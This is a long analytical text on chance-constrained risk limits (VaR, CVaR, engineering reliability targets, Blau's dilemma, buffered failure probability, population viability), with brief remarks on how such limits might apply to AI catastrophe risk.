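Banks adopted a version of Telser's rule on a large scale in the 1990s. Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with a given probability over a given period. If a bank has a 1 percent VaR of $10 million over ten days, it expects to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of a hundred. Keeping VaR below a limit imposes a chance constraint on losses. From 1998, banking regulators allowed large banks to use VaR to set the capital they hold against market losses, in the hope of making big failures rarer.

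Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a sensible investor would do under such a limit. Their investor has ordinary preferences and dislikes risk. She maximises the expected utility of her wealth W at the end of the period, subject to

P(W ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − δ

The model lets the investor trade continuously and, in effect, buy protection against any particular state of the market. Relative to the probability of each event, protection against a crash costs more than protection against a mild fall, because money is scarcest in a crash. The limit requires her to stay above the floor with probability 1 − δ but lets her choose the states in which she falls below it, so the cheapest way to comply is to go unprotected in the worst states.

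If the market does well, she stays above the floor without protection. If it does moderately badly, she has bought just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst states, whose total probability is exactly δ, she has no protection. The boundary of these worst states does not depend on her wealth or on how much she dislikes risk. The protection costs money, so she ends up with less in both the good states and the worst ones than she would have without the limit.

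In one of Basak and Shapiro's settings, an investor starts with 100 and must finish the year with at least 90, but is allowed a 1 percent chance of falling short. Just inside the worst 1 percent of outcomes, she has about 40 left, while an investor without the limit has about 45. If the market does slightly better, she has 90, so she never finishes between about 40 and 90.

That gap also makes her gamble. If the market has dropped and she is close to the boundary before the end of the year, a small rise will leave her with 90 and a small fall with 40. She then puts a larger fraction of her money in shares than she would with no limit. Roy's rule leads to the same variance-seeking, but this investor is averse to risk and only has to satisfy a cap.

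Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead of its probability:

E[ξ · max(floor − W, 0)] ≤ ε

Here ξ is the price of a unit of wealth in each state, per unit of probability, and it is highest in a crash. The left side is what it would cost today to insure every shortfall below the floor. Now each extra dollar of shortfall counts against the limit, so the investor buys some protection even against the worst states. She ends up with more wealth in those states than an investor without the limit would, and never puts a larger fraction of her money in shares than that investor does.

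In many realistic cases, the VaR investor's losses in the worst states are two to ten times those of an investor with an expected-loss limit, though the gap nearly disappears for cautious investors over short periods. The VaR investor's losses in those states are only 1 to 10 percent higher than those of an investor with no limit, so VaR's main failing is that it doesn't reduce large losses.

When many investors have VaR limits, their behaviour changes the market. Basak and Shapiro find that share prices become more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, reach a more favourable result with their version of the model, in which VaR limits usually calm the market and make severe losses less likely. But investors with limits still switch to gambling in very bad states, and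 this sometimes makes extreme losses more likely, especially if δ is large. Both studies are theoretical, so they describe how a limit changes incentives but don't measure how much of any actual crash it caused.

### The price of ruin

A defender of Telser's rule could say that δ was never meant to be sacred and that a sensible investor would adjust it to suit the options. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, asks what preferences would justify the rule on that reading. Like the coin-toss example in the previous section, his analysis begins from the fact that a fixed δ violates both continuity and independence. He then supposes that the investor cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, but accepts the axioms. By a result of Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, she must maximise

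E(W) + c · P(W < s)

where s is the wealth she needs to survive financially and c is a negative number. Her utility is simply W if she has at least s, and W + c if she has less. Ruin works like a fine of fixed size, and c plays the same role as the weight λ on risk in the last section.

Someone with this utility function behaves quite sensibly if she starts above s. She never accepts a fair bet that could ruin her, and she always puts at least a little money into a favourable one. If she starts below s, she seeks risk, because she already bears the penalty and a win could remove it by lifting her above s. Arzac did not regard this risk-seeking as a defect, and cited research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors as support.

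The trouble is that a risk limit can select a portfolio that no such investor would want, however large or small her fine. In Arzac's example, scaled up to a starting wealth of 100 and a survival level of 50, three portfolios matter:

| Portfolio | Chance of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35% | 89 |
| Middle | 55% | 97 |
| Bold | 75% | 112 |

An investor with a 60 percent limit on the chance of ruin picks the middle portfolio. But moving from cautious to middle adds 20 percentage points of risk for a gain of 8 in expected wealth, while moving from middle to bold adds another 20 points for a gain of about 16. Anyone whose fine is small enough to make the first step worthwhile should therefore take the second as well. A coin toss between cautious and bold has the same 55 percent chance of ruin as the middle portfolio, but a higher expected wealth of about 101.

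Portfolios like the middle one do not arise when returns are normally distributed and have means above s. Arzac concludes that an investor who accepts expected utility should work out the highest expected wealth available at each level of risk and then choose, rather than fix δ in advance. The same advice applies outside finance. A limit is easier to defend if the people who set it have looked at how much would be lost under a slightly stricter or looser one.

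### Rice farmers in the Philippines

Poor farmers are a natural test of safety first because a bad harvest can cost them their livelihood. Development economists have long suspected that fear of such a loss makes them use too little fertiliser, which raises the average harvest but also makes it more variable. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, tests this idea with a rule he calls lexicographic safety first. Each farming technique i gets two scores, which the farmer compares in dictionary order:

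V(i) = 1 − max[δ, P(profit of i < d)]

E(i) = expected profit of i

Any technique with a risk of δ or less gets the same first score, 1 − δ, so the farmer chooses among safe-enough techniques by profit. If no technique is safe enough, the farmer takes the one with the lowest risk, so the rule produces a choice even when Telser's does not. It also avoids the circular preferences of the tolerance band in the previous section, because each technique's score depends only on its own risk. Above δ, however, the rule gives lower risk lexical priority over profit.

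To apply the rule, Roumasset calculated a disaster level for each of 67 rice farmers in two Philippine provinces, using data for 1971 and 1972. He added up the family's necessary household spending, primary school costs and urgent debts, then subtracted savings, other income, assets it could easily sell and emergency loans it could get at less than 100 percent interest. He divided the result by the area of the farm to get the profit per hectare that the family needed to avoid selling things it could not easily replace. He then used experimental yields and the farmers' reports of past crop damage to estimate the chance of falling short at each level of fertiliser.

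He then compared the amount of fertiliser farmers used with two predictions, one from the safety-first rule and one that assumed farmers maximise expected profit. The profit model explained 58 percent of the variation between farmers and the safety-first model 53 percent, so adding a concern for safety did not improve the prediction.

The farmers may still have taken safety into account, because for most of them the two models predicted nearly the same amount of fertiliser. Fertiliser made profits more variable, but it also raised them enough that a family was often less likely to fall short. For farmers who needed more than 400 pesos per hectare, more fertiliser lowered the risk of disaster. For those who needed between 200 and 400, the safest amount was usually slightly above the most profitable one. Fertiliser increased the risk only for farmers who needed less than 200, and the most profitable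 amount was still safe enough for them, so safety and profit conflicted only where using more fertiliser was safer.

A family far below what it needs may be safer with a variable crop than with a reliable one that never yields enough. Economists who expected the opposite had equated variance with danger. Roumasset (2024) notes in *The Microeconomics of Agricultural Development* that earlier writers had analysed such risk-taking out of desperation, among them Kunreuther and Wright in *Safety-First, Gambling, and the Subsistence Farmer*.

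### When safety first is reasonable

Safety first makes most sense when the harm jumps sharply at d. In one of Roumasset's examples, a family that has to sell its water buffalo can no longer prepare its land, and may then lose the right to farm it. Losing a little more money after that hardly matters. If the jump is large compared with everything else at stake, an expected-utility maximiser will also care mostly about the probability of crossing d. A family with reliable information about that probability, and no easy way to put values on everything else, could reasonably follow Roumasset's rule.

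A safety-first rule can make even gambling reasonable. If a safe crop is certain to earn a family too little to keep its farm, a risky crop at least gives it a chance. A bank close to bankruptcy is in a similar position, but when its gamble fails, depositors or taxpayers bear much of the extra loss. The bank's owners lose their stake whether the failure is large or small, but a larger failure is worse for society. Regulators therefore have good reason to consider how large a bank's failure could be, as well as how probable it is.

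Human extinction is also a sharp threshold, so a rule that ignores the size of a failure loses nothing when extinction is the only failure it covers. But many proposed limits on AI concern less final harms, and for those the size matters. For example, a limit on the probability that an AI system helps kill more than a thousand people treats two thousand deaths and a billion deaths alike. A developer could comply by preventing the smaller disasters, if they are cheaper to prevent, and leaving the risk of the largest one unchanged.

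### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, is the most widely used repair for this blindness. Instead of asking where the worst outcomes begin, it takes their average. A 1 percent CVaR is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of outcomes. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give several equivalent definitions. The most practical one, for a loss X, is

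CVaR = min over C of { C + E[max(X − C, 0)] / δ }

C is a trial cutoff. The formula divides the average amount by which losses exceed C by δ, then adds C. The VaR is the value of C that gives the smallest total.

If the two investments from earlier both break even in ordinary years, the one with a 1 percent chance of losing 21 percent has a 1 percent CVaR of 21 percent. For the one with a 0.9 percent chance of losing everything, the worst 1 percent of outcomes is nine-tenths total loss and one-tenth breaking even, so its CVaR is 90 percent. An investor who minimises CVaR picks the first. She also prefers a safe return of 3 percent to Roy's gamble, because the gamble, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40 percent, loses an average of about 83 percent in its worst 5 percent of outcomes.

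Another advantage of CVaR is that the risk of two combined portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate risks, whereas two portfolios that each look safe by VaR can fail the same test when combined. Basak and Shapiro recommend a slightly different limit, which counts every shortfall below a fixed floor and weights it by market prices. Both measures account for the size of a loss as well as its probability.

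CVaR averages the worst losses, so an investor who uses it has to know how bad they are. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR can perform worse than VaR on new data if the model of extreme losses is poor, because VaR leaves out the part of the distribution that people estimate least well. Investors can at least learn from past market crashes, but for an AI catastrophe the average would depend almost entirely on assumptions.

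If the loss is all or nothing, CVaR also stops distinguishing between risks once the probability of extinction reaches δ. Let extinction be a loss of size L with probability p. If p is below δ, CVaR is pL/δ, so minimising it is the same as minimising the probability of extinction. If p is δ or more, the worst δ of outcomes are all extinction, and CVaR equals L whatever p is. A 5 percent CVaR would therefore rate a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance of extinction as equally bad. An expected-loss limit still distinguishes between them because, without market prices, its left side is pL for every p. For a fixed L, this makes it a chance constraint with δ equal to ε/L. But setting ε requires deciding how large L is, and putting survival first was attractive partly because it avoided that decision.

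## Limits on failure probability in engineering

No bridge, aircraft or reactor is perfectly safe, so engineers must decide how much risk to accept before they build one. They usually compare the cost of extra safety with the losses from failure, or look at how often similar things have failed before. People who put survival first hope to avoid the cost comparison.

### From a limit to a safety margin

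Chance-constrained programming is a method for finding the cheapest plan that keeps the probability of failure at or below a limit. It permits some failures because meeting every requirement in all circumstances may be impossible or far too expensive. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) introduced the method for industrial planning problems that involve a series of decisions over time. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) showed that under certain conditions a planner can turn such a problem into one with no random quantities.

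A single beam is enough to show how this works. Let r be the strength of the beam and S the largest load on it in a year. Suppose S follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 20. The engineer wants the cheapest beam that satisfies

P(S > r) ≤ δ

A normal variable lands more than z standard deviations above its mean with probability Φ(−z). The constraint is therefore the same as

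r ≥ 100 + 20z, where Φ(−z) = δ

The requirement no longer contains a random load, just an ordinary safety margin of 20z. If δ is one in a thousand, z is 3.09 and the beam needs a strength of 162. If δ is one in a million, z is 4.75 and it needs 195. So if the load really is normal, a limit a thousand times stricter requires a beam only about 20 percent stronger.

Engineers usually state the limit as a reliability index, β, defined by

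failure probability = Φ(−β)

For the beam, β is (r − 100)/20, the number of standard deviations between the average load and the strength. Roy's investor in the previous section maximises the same ratio, (m − d)/σ. A β of 3.8 requires a strength of 176 and gives a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

A reliability index, β, is hard to interpret without the period it covers. The European code EN 1990 recommends a β of 3.8 for ordinary buildings over fifty years. If the years are independent, this is equivalent to a β of about 4.7 for a single year, or between one and two failures per million buildings each year.

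Few designers calculate β. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) describes three levels of decision in ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability. Engineers maximise expected utility for exceptional structures, design to a target β when only the uncertainties are unusual, and otherwise apply fixed safety factors, which increase the assumed load and reduce the assumed strength. Specialists choose the factors to meet the target, and Köhler argues that they should choose the target to come as close as possible to maximising expected utility. On this view, a chance constraint is a shortcut for people who don't have time for the full expected-utility calculation.

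### Targets that depend on the price of safety

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, or JCSS, an international group of experts, publishes target values that show how this works in practice. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends these values of β for one year, with approximate failure probabilities:

| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
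| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

Silos and masts are examples of structures whose failure would have minor consequences. Failure would have moderate consequences for offices and apartment buildings, and large ones for hospitals, theatres and main bridges. The permitted risk varies a thousandfold across the table, mostly because of differences in the cost of making a structure safer. A hospital is allowed to be a hundred times more likely to collapse if extra strength is expensive than if it is cheap. Going from minor to large consequences lowers the permitted risk only ten- to twentyfold.

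JCSS obtained the values from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures and checked them against experience. It applies the same reasoning to exceptions. Existing buildings should usually have lower reliability targets than new ones, because strengthening them costs more. Structures meant to last less than ten years can also have lower targets. JCSS recommends a lower target when loads or strengths are very uncertain, as in many earthquake designs, because a high one would be prohibitively expensive. Someone who put safety first would instead require more protection where less is known.

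The table covers failures whose total cost, including construction, is up to ten times the cost of construction. Above that ratio, if the losses are also large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and adds that it may be better not to build the structure at all. The targets are therefore meant only for moderate disasters.

Köhler sets out the cost calculation behind such targets. Let c be the cost of one more unit of strength, F the total cost of a failure, γ the annual interest rate and ω the yearly chance that the structure becomes obsolete. Strength is at its best level when the yearly cost of one more unit equals the yearly loss it prevents:

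c · (γ + ω) = F · (fall in annual failure probability per unit of strength)

For the beam, the fall in probability is φ(β)/20, where φ is the height of the normal curve, so

φ(β) = 20c · (γ + ω) / F

One standard deviation of extra strength costs 20c. With γ + ω at 5 percent, the best β is 3.7 when a failure costs 100 times that amount, 4.2 when it costs 1,000 times, and 4.75 when it costs 10,000 times. These values are close to three in the JCSS table. Each time the cost of failure rises tenfold, the best failure probability falls about elevenfold, so the limit should be stricter for worse disasters but never zero for a finite one.

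A purely financial calculation might give too little weight to people's lives, so ISO 2394 also sets a minimum reliability. Designers must keep adding strength as long as it saves lives for less than society is willing to pay. The standard estimates this willingness to pay from national income, life expectancy and the balance between work and leisure, and uses it much like the value of a statistical life. *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design* (Sykora, Holicky and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ten expected deaths per collapse and 5.1 million Swiss francs per life. The minimum β is then 4.2, or 1.3 failures per 100,000 structures a year. This minimum still depends on the cost of safety, dropping by about 0.5 if safety costs ten times as much and by more than 1 if it costs a hundred times as much.

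Sykora and colleagues also describe limits that ignore cost. An individual risk criterion caps the risk an activity may impose on any one person, typically at one in a million a year, and operators must reduce any higher risk whatever the ratio of costs to benefits. The cap is there for fairness, because total costs and benefits can look good even if a few people bear most of the danger. It is a true chance constraint, and it puts safety ahead of cost until the risk is back under the limit.

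Group risk criteria restrict accidents by size. A common form is

F ≤ a / N^k

where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. If k is 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. A 1998 version of ISO 2394 suggested k = 2 and a = 0.01, which allows a collapse with a hundred deaths once in a million years. Nobody designed this curve for human extinction. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would permit about one chance in six billion trillion a year, and no calculation could show that a technology meets such a limit.

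There is no settled way to set a and k. Sykora and colleagues compare several published criteria and find that they differ by more than a factor of a hundred, largely because some apply to a whole country's structures and others to one building or one beam. The cost-based targets also differ. For ordinary buildings over fifty years, the JCSS target permits roughly nine times as many failures as EN 1990 does. *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization* (2021) attributes some of the inconsistency to different ways of pricing a death, and proposes treating human safety separately from cost efficiency.

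### Aircraft, reactors and the British regime

Outside structural engineering, many limits come from past accident rates. Sykora and colleagues describe one for European railways, derived from accident records on the assumption that the safety of recent decades was acceptable. For every billion train-kilometres, it allows one accident with up to ten deaths. A 50-kilometre tunnel with 200 trains a day has 3.65 million train-kilometres a year, so the limit allows such an accident there about once in 300 years. For accidents with hundreds of deaths, the limit is once in 30,000 years.

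Aviation's limit of one in a billion has a similar origin. Regulators in the 1970s started from a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these to faults in aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred kinds of fault that could destroy it and divided the total equally among them, which gave a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each kind. People often quote this figure as if it were the permitted risk of a crash, which is at least a hundred times higher.

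The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on comparisons with other dangers. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent each to its neighbours' risk of accidental death and their risk of dying from cancer. Because those risks are hard to calculate for each plant, the commission also uses a simpler benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. If the world's roughly 400 reactors just met this benchmark, a core would be damaged every 25 years on average. A core can melt without releasing much radiation, so the benchmark is not a limit on public disasters.

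British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses two thresholds. It rejects an activity in all but exceptional cases if the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public. If the risk is below 1 in a million, it usually requires no further precautions. Between these thresholds, the employer must adopt any further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a test that dates back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine.

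Suppose a precaution would prevent 0.01 expected deaths, and preventing a death is worth £2 million, so the benefit is £20,000. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports the precaution if it costs no more than that. If a "grossly disproportionate" cost is one more than three times the benefit, the employer has to take the precaution even if it costs £60,000. The law sets no single multiplier, and inspectors expect a larger one where the danger is greater.

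This regime avoids two faults of the rules in the first section by giving safety extra but finite weight. In Case A, a society that applied the British test with a multiplier of three would spend about 31 percent of its income on safety, compared with 11.5 percent under the 1 percent limit, 26 percent under expected utility and 80 percent under lexical priority. However, the regime is vague. Sykora and colleagues note that the two thresholds are often a factor of a hundred apart, which they consider too much flexibility in practical cases.

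None of these regimes gives safety lexical priority. Most of the limits are based on costs, past accidents or comparison with other dangers. An engineer who always put safety ahead of cost would never finish a bridge, because it could always be made safer. The caps on individual risk come closest to lexical priority, but once a design meets them, the designer can weigh further safety against cost.

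### Blau's dilemma

A fixed limit can penalise people for finding out how dangerous something is. Suppose a machine has a 4 percent chance of being in a bad state. If it is, it will fail unless the owner buys protection, which costs 10. The law permits a failure probability of up to 5 percent.

If the owner knows nothing more, her risk of failure is 4 percent, so she complies with the limit without buying protection. Suppose she can learn the true state for free. In the 4 percent of cases where the state is bad, the probability of failure becomes 100 percent and she has to buy protection. Her expected cost rises from 0 to 0.4, so under the rule the information is worth −0.4.

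A less accurate test does less damage. Suppose a test detects half of the bad states and never gives a false alarm. The owner gets an alarm 2 percent of the time, and when she does, she buys protection. Without an alarm, her remaining risk is 2/98, or about 2 percent, and she buys nothing.

| What the owner learns | Expected cost | Chance of failure | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4% | – |
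| Half of the bad states | 0.2 | 2% | −0.2 |
| The true state | 0.4 | 0% | −0.4 |

The safest row scores worst because the rule assigns no value to reducing risk that was already under the limit. If failure instead had a cost of 100, the owner's expected loss would be 4 without information and 0.4 with it, so she would pay up to 3.6 for it.

Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) contains an example with the same ordering, in which perfect information is worth less than a sample and both have negative value. Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), describing the dilemma as one Blau believed he had found. They also complained, perhaps fairly, that he had only hinted at his wider argument about Bayesian and classical statistics, but this does not affect his calculation.

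Critics soon went further than Blau. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compares the method with models in which the planner pays to correct any shortfall. It finds little evidence that people applied chance constraints with the necessary care, and calls the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

Jagannathan tried to defend chance constraints in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985). In his model, the planner is unsure about one parameter of the probability distribution and can observe a random sample before deciding. He gave the planner a utility function and obtained sensible values for the sample. LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that adding the utility function creates a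 problem that is not equivalent to the original, so the sensible values do not refute Blau. Nau reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

LaValle's objection is right. Arzac's portfolios in the previous section showed that a fine for ruin and a cap on its probability can lead to different choices, so replacing the cap with a fine changes the rule instead of defending it.

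### Before or after the signal

The dilemma arises because the limit applies to the owner's risk after she has seen the result. The law could instead set a 5 percent limit on the average failure probability of her whole plan, which specifies what she will do after each possible result. The plan to buy nothing, whatever the test shows, has a failure probability of 4 percent, so it would still be allowed. Since she could always ignore the result, free information could never make her worse off.

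The same condition matters in other theories of choice. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers decision-makers who have a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value. Free information never hurts them if they may ignore it, but it can if they must act on it.

Applying the limit earlier, however, allows the owner to do nothing even after she learns that the machine is certain to fail, because her plan was acceptable on average. Few courts would accept that defence after an accident. If the chance of a bad state is 8 percent, she must act, but only enough to bring the average chance of failure down to 5 percent. She can therefore leave unprotected five of every eight machines that she knows will fail.

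It also reopens the coin-toss loophole from the section on lexical priority. A regulator can close that loophole only by applying the limit after the toss, but has to apply the limit before the test to protect the value of information, so no single timing does both. The better solution is probably to apply the limit after both the toss and the test, and to make the test compulsory so that the owner cannot choose to stay ignorant.

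### Owners who would rather not know

Blau assumes an owner who attaches no cost to failure, which is extreme. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) studies a more realistic case in which owners suffer from a failure, but less than society does. The regulator orders a repair whenever the probability of failure exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a repair costs 10, and a failure costs the owner 50 and society as a whole 200. Without a regulator, the owner would repair only if the risk of failure exceeded 10/50, or 20 percent. The right threshold for society is 10/200, or 5 percent, so the regulator sets the limit there. The risk is currently estimated at 4 percent, and an inspection would revise that estimate to 2 or 6 percent, with equal chances.

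The limit forces owners to make the right repairs, but it also gives them a reason to avoid learning that repairs are needed. Without the inspection, the owner's expected loss is 4 percent of 50, or 2. With it, she is equally likely to face a 2 percent risk, with an expected loss of 1, or a compulsory repair costing 10. Her average loss is then 5.5, so she would pay up to 3.5 to prevent a free inspection. Society's expected loss is 8 without the inspection. With it, the loss is either 4 or 10, an average of 7, so society gains 1 from the inspection.

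This problem arises when partial evidence moves the risk into the range between 5 and 20 percent, where the owner and society disagree about whether prevention is worth paying for. Perfect information doesn't cause it here, because an owner who knew that the asset would fail would pay 10 to avoid losing 50, with or without a law.

Near the threshold, evidence that barely changes the estimated risk can change the decision. If the risk is 4.99 percent, a test that moves it to 4.97 or 5.01 percent has a 50 percent chance of triggering a repair. If the risk is 5.01 percent, an owner might pay several units for a similar test that could lower it to 4.99 and spare her the repair, even though she would learn almost nothing. Pozzi and colleagues prove that such jumps in the value of evidence can occur wherever a rule depends on a belief about failure, however little the evidence changes that belief.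 Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, find that both avoidance and overvaluation also occur when an owner makes maintenance decisions over many years as new evidence arrives.

Managers may have other reasons to stay ignorant of a risk. Pozzi and colleagues point to the legal difference between negligence, which is a failure to take care, and recklessness, which is exposing others to a known risk. Recklessness usually carries a heavier penalty, so a manager may prefer not to know about the risk. They also cite an environmental clean-up in which the managers took few samples, to reduce the chance that the results would contradict a computer model that predicted success.

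The main proposed remedy is to make the owner bear the whole cost of a failure. If she also had to pay society 150 after a failure, her own threshold would fall to 5 percent, the limit would be redundant, and information would never hurt her. A regulator could instead charge her in advance, in proportion to the current probability of failure. Only the advance charge would work if a failure would bankrupt the owner or leave nobody to collect the fine. Regulators can also subsidise inspections or require them by law. AI companies under a risk limit would face the same incentives, since they choose many of their own safety tests.

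### Probabilities that nobody can check

All of these limits depend on calculated probabilities, and the calculation is least reliable at the far end of the distribution, where failures happen. The beam with a strength of 176 has a failure probability of 7 in 100,000 if the load is normally distributed. But engineers often use a Gumbel distribution for the largest load of the year, as Sykora and colleagues do in their railway bridge example. This distribution makes extreme loads more likely. With the same mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20, it gives the beam a failure probability of 0.43 percent, about sixty times higher. The beam would need a strength of 240 to restore the original level of safety.

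Engineers may not discover the mistake for a long time. If the Gumbel distribution is the right one, there is still an 81 percent chance that no load will exceed 176 in fifty years. Engineers can look for clues in the shape of the distribution of ordinary loads, but any conclusion about extreme loads is an extrapolation.

Stricter limits would take too long to verify by testing. To be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without it. A single aircraft flying continuously would take 340,000 years to accumulate those hours. Ten thousand aircraft would take 34 years, which is longer than many aircraft stay in service. Regulators have to certify a design before it enters service, so they rely on analysis, component tests and backup systems.

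The analysis can be wrong. Suppose the limit is one in a billion and engineers calculate that a design meets it, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have overlooked something and the true risk is one in ten thousand. The overall probability of failure is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit. Nearly all of that comes from the possible oversight, so calculating the known faults more precisely would not help.

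JCSS's *Probabilistic Model Code* treats a probability as a degree of belief, which is at best an estimate of the real frequency and is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The targets in the JCSS table also exclude human error and apply to structures as designed rather than as built. A target of one in 100,000 is therefore not a forecast that one building in 100,000 will collapse.

Köhler explains why the targets can be useful anyway. The best strength depends on how much each extra unit of strength reduces the failure probability, not on the total probability. Suppose construction mistakes cause one building in 10,000 to collapse, however strong the design is. The true failure rate may then be ten times the target, but a stronger design would not prevent those mistakes, so the designer should still choose the same strength. A target that comes from a cost calculation can therefore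 be useful even if the estimate of the total failure probability is far off.

A limit that is supposed to guarantee safety has no such tolerance, because the guarantee is false if the total is wrong by a factor of ten. Köhler also warns that a target suits only situations sufficiently similar to those specialists derived it for. Copying a figure such as one in a billion into a new field leaves behind the accident records and cost calculations that gave it meaning.

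### Buffered failure probability

Like Value-at-Risk, a plain failure probability does not account for how badly a design fails or for near misses, such as a load just below a beam's strength. Rockafellar and Royset proposed buffered failure probability to address this. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (Chaudhuri, Kramer and colleagues, 2021) explains it and compares it with the usual method.

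To calculate the buffered failure probability, an engineer ranks all outcomes from worst to best. She starts with the worst and keeps adding the next worst until the average of the group has fallen to the failure threshold. The total probability of that group is the buffered failure probability. The group includes every failure and some near misses, which form the buffer.

Suppose two designs both have a 1 percent chance of an overload each year, and in all other years the load stays 10 units below the threshold. The overload is 1 unit for the first design and 100 units for the second. For the first design, failures contribute 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 above the threshold. Near misses with a probability of 0.1 percent offset this (0.001 × 10 = 0.01), so the buffered probability is 1.1 percent. For the second, failures contribute 0.01 × 100 = 1. Near misses need a probability of 10 percent to offset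 this, so the buffered probability is 11 percent. A 5 percent limit on the buffered probability permits the first design and rejects the second, while any limit on the plain probability permits both or rejects both.

The buffered failure probability is never lower than the ordinary one. It is e (about 2.7) times as high if the excess of loads over any high level is exponentially distributed, and the ratio is almost the same for the beam with a normal load and a β of 3.8. Limiting the beam's buffered probability to 7 in 100,000 would raise its required strength only from 176 to 181. A load with a fatter tail would require a larger increase, so the margin grows where failures would be worse.

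The buffered probability also responds more smoothly than the plain probability to changes in the threshold. Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example in which a quantity equals −1 with probability 80 percent, 0 with probability 10 percent and 1 with probability 10 percent. If failure means exceeding a threshold just below 0, the plain probability of failure is 20 percent. Moving the threshold to exactly 0 cuts the plain probability to 10 percent, while the buffered probability stays at about 30 percent. This is useful because regulators often choose thresholds by judgement and revise them later.

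A limit on buffered failure probability is mathematically the same as a limit on conditional Value-at-Risk, so it relies just as heavily on estimates of the worst outcomes. The buffered probability can also depend on how the engineer measures an overload. The plain failure probability is the same whether she uses the difference between load and strength or their ratio, but the size of an overload differs between the two scales. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that engineers had seldom used buffered failure probability by 2021. Researchers are still developing methods for it, and *Composite Optimization using Local Models and Global Approximations* (2026) uses the design of a system with many components, under a buffered limit, as one of its motivating examples.

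The buffer adds almost nothing for human extinction, because every failure is the same size and a limit on the buffered probability is just a stricter limit on the plain one. It also does not solve Blau's dilemma, because bad news can push a buffered probability over its limit as easily as a plain one. The buffer helps most with accidents that vary in size, such as power failures, floods or AI disasters short of extinction, provided someone can estimate how large they might be.

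## Extinction limits and survival behaviour in ecology

Conservation biologists also set limits on the probability of failure, which for them means extinction. These limits must specify a time span, because every species eventually dies out.

### Minimum viable populations

In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer defined a minimum viable population as the smallest isolated population with a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, despite the foreseeable effects of natural catastrophes and of chance variation in births, weather and genes. This is a chance constraint with δ at 1 percent. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) note in *Minimum viable populations* that Shaffer chose both numbers "tentatively and arbitrarily", because society as well as science has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most later studies used a 5 percent extinction risk over 50 or 100 years.

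Biologists usually calculate extinction risk with population viability analysis. They estimate a population's birth and death rates and how much these vary, simulate its future many times, and count how often it dies out before a given date. To find the minimum viable population, they change the starting size until they reach the smallest one that keeps the extinction risk within the set limit.

If the only data are yearly counts, a formula can replace the simulation. Morris, Doak and colleagues, in *A Practical Handbook for Population Viability Analysis*, explain a method in which the logarithm of the population changes each year by a random amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a population of N animals with no upward or downward trend (μ = 0), the probability of falling to a threshold q within t years is

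P = 2Φ(−ln(N/q) / (σ√t))

The factor of 2 appears because a population that touches the threshold is equally likely to end above or below it, so touching it is twice as likely as ending below it. The threshold can be higher than zero, since the last few animals may not find mates.

Take a herd of 500 with σ at 0.2 and a threshold of 10. Its risk is 0.6 percent over 50 years, 5 percent over 100 years and 54 percent over 1,000 years. The same formula gives the smallest herd that meets each limit:

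| Limit on extinction risk | Smallest herd that meets it |
|---|---|
| 5% in 50 years | 160 |
| 10% in 100 years | 270 |
| 5% in 100 years | 500 |
| 1% in 100 years | 1,700 |
| 1% in 1,000 years (Shaffer) | 120 million |

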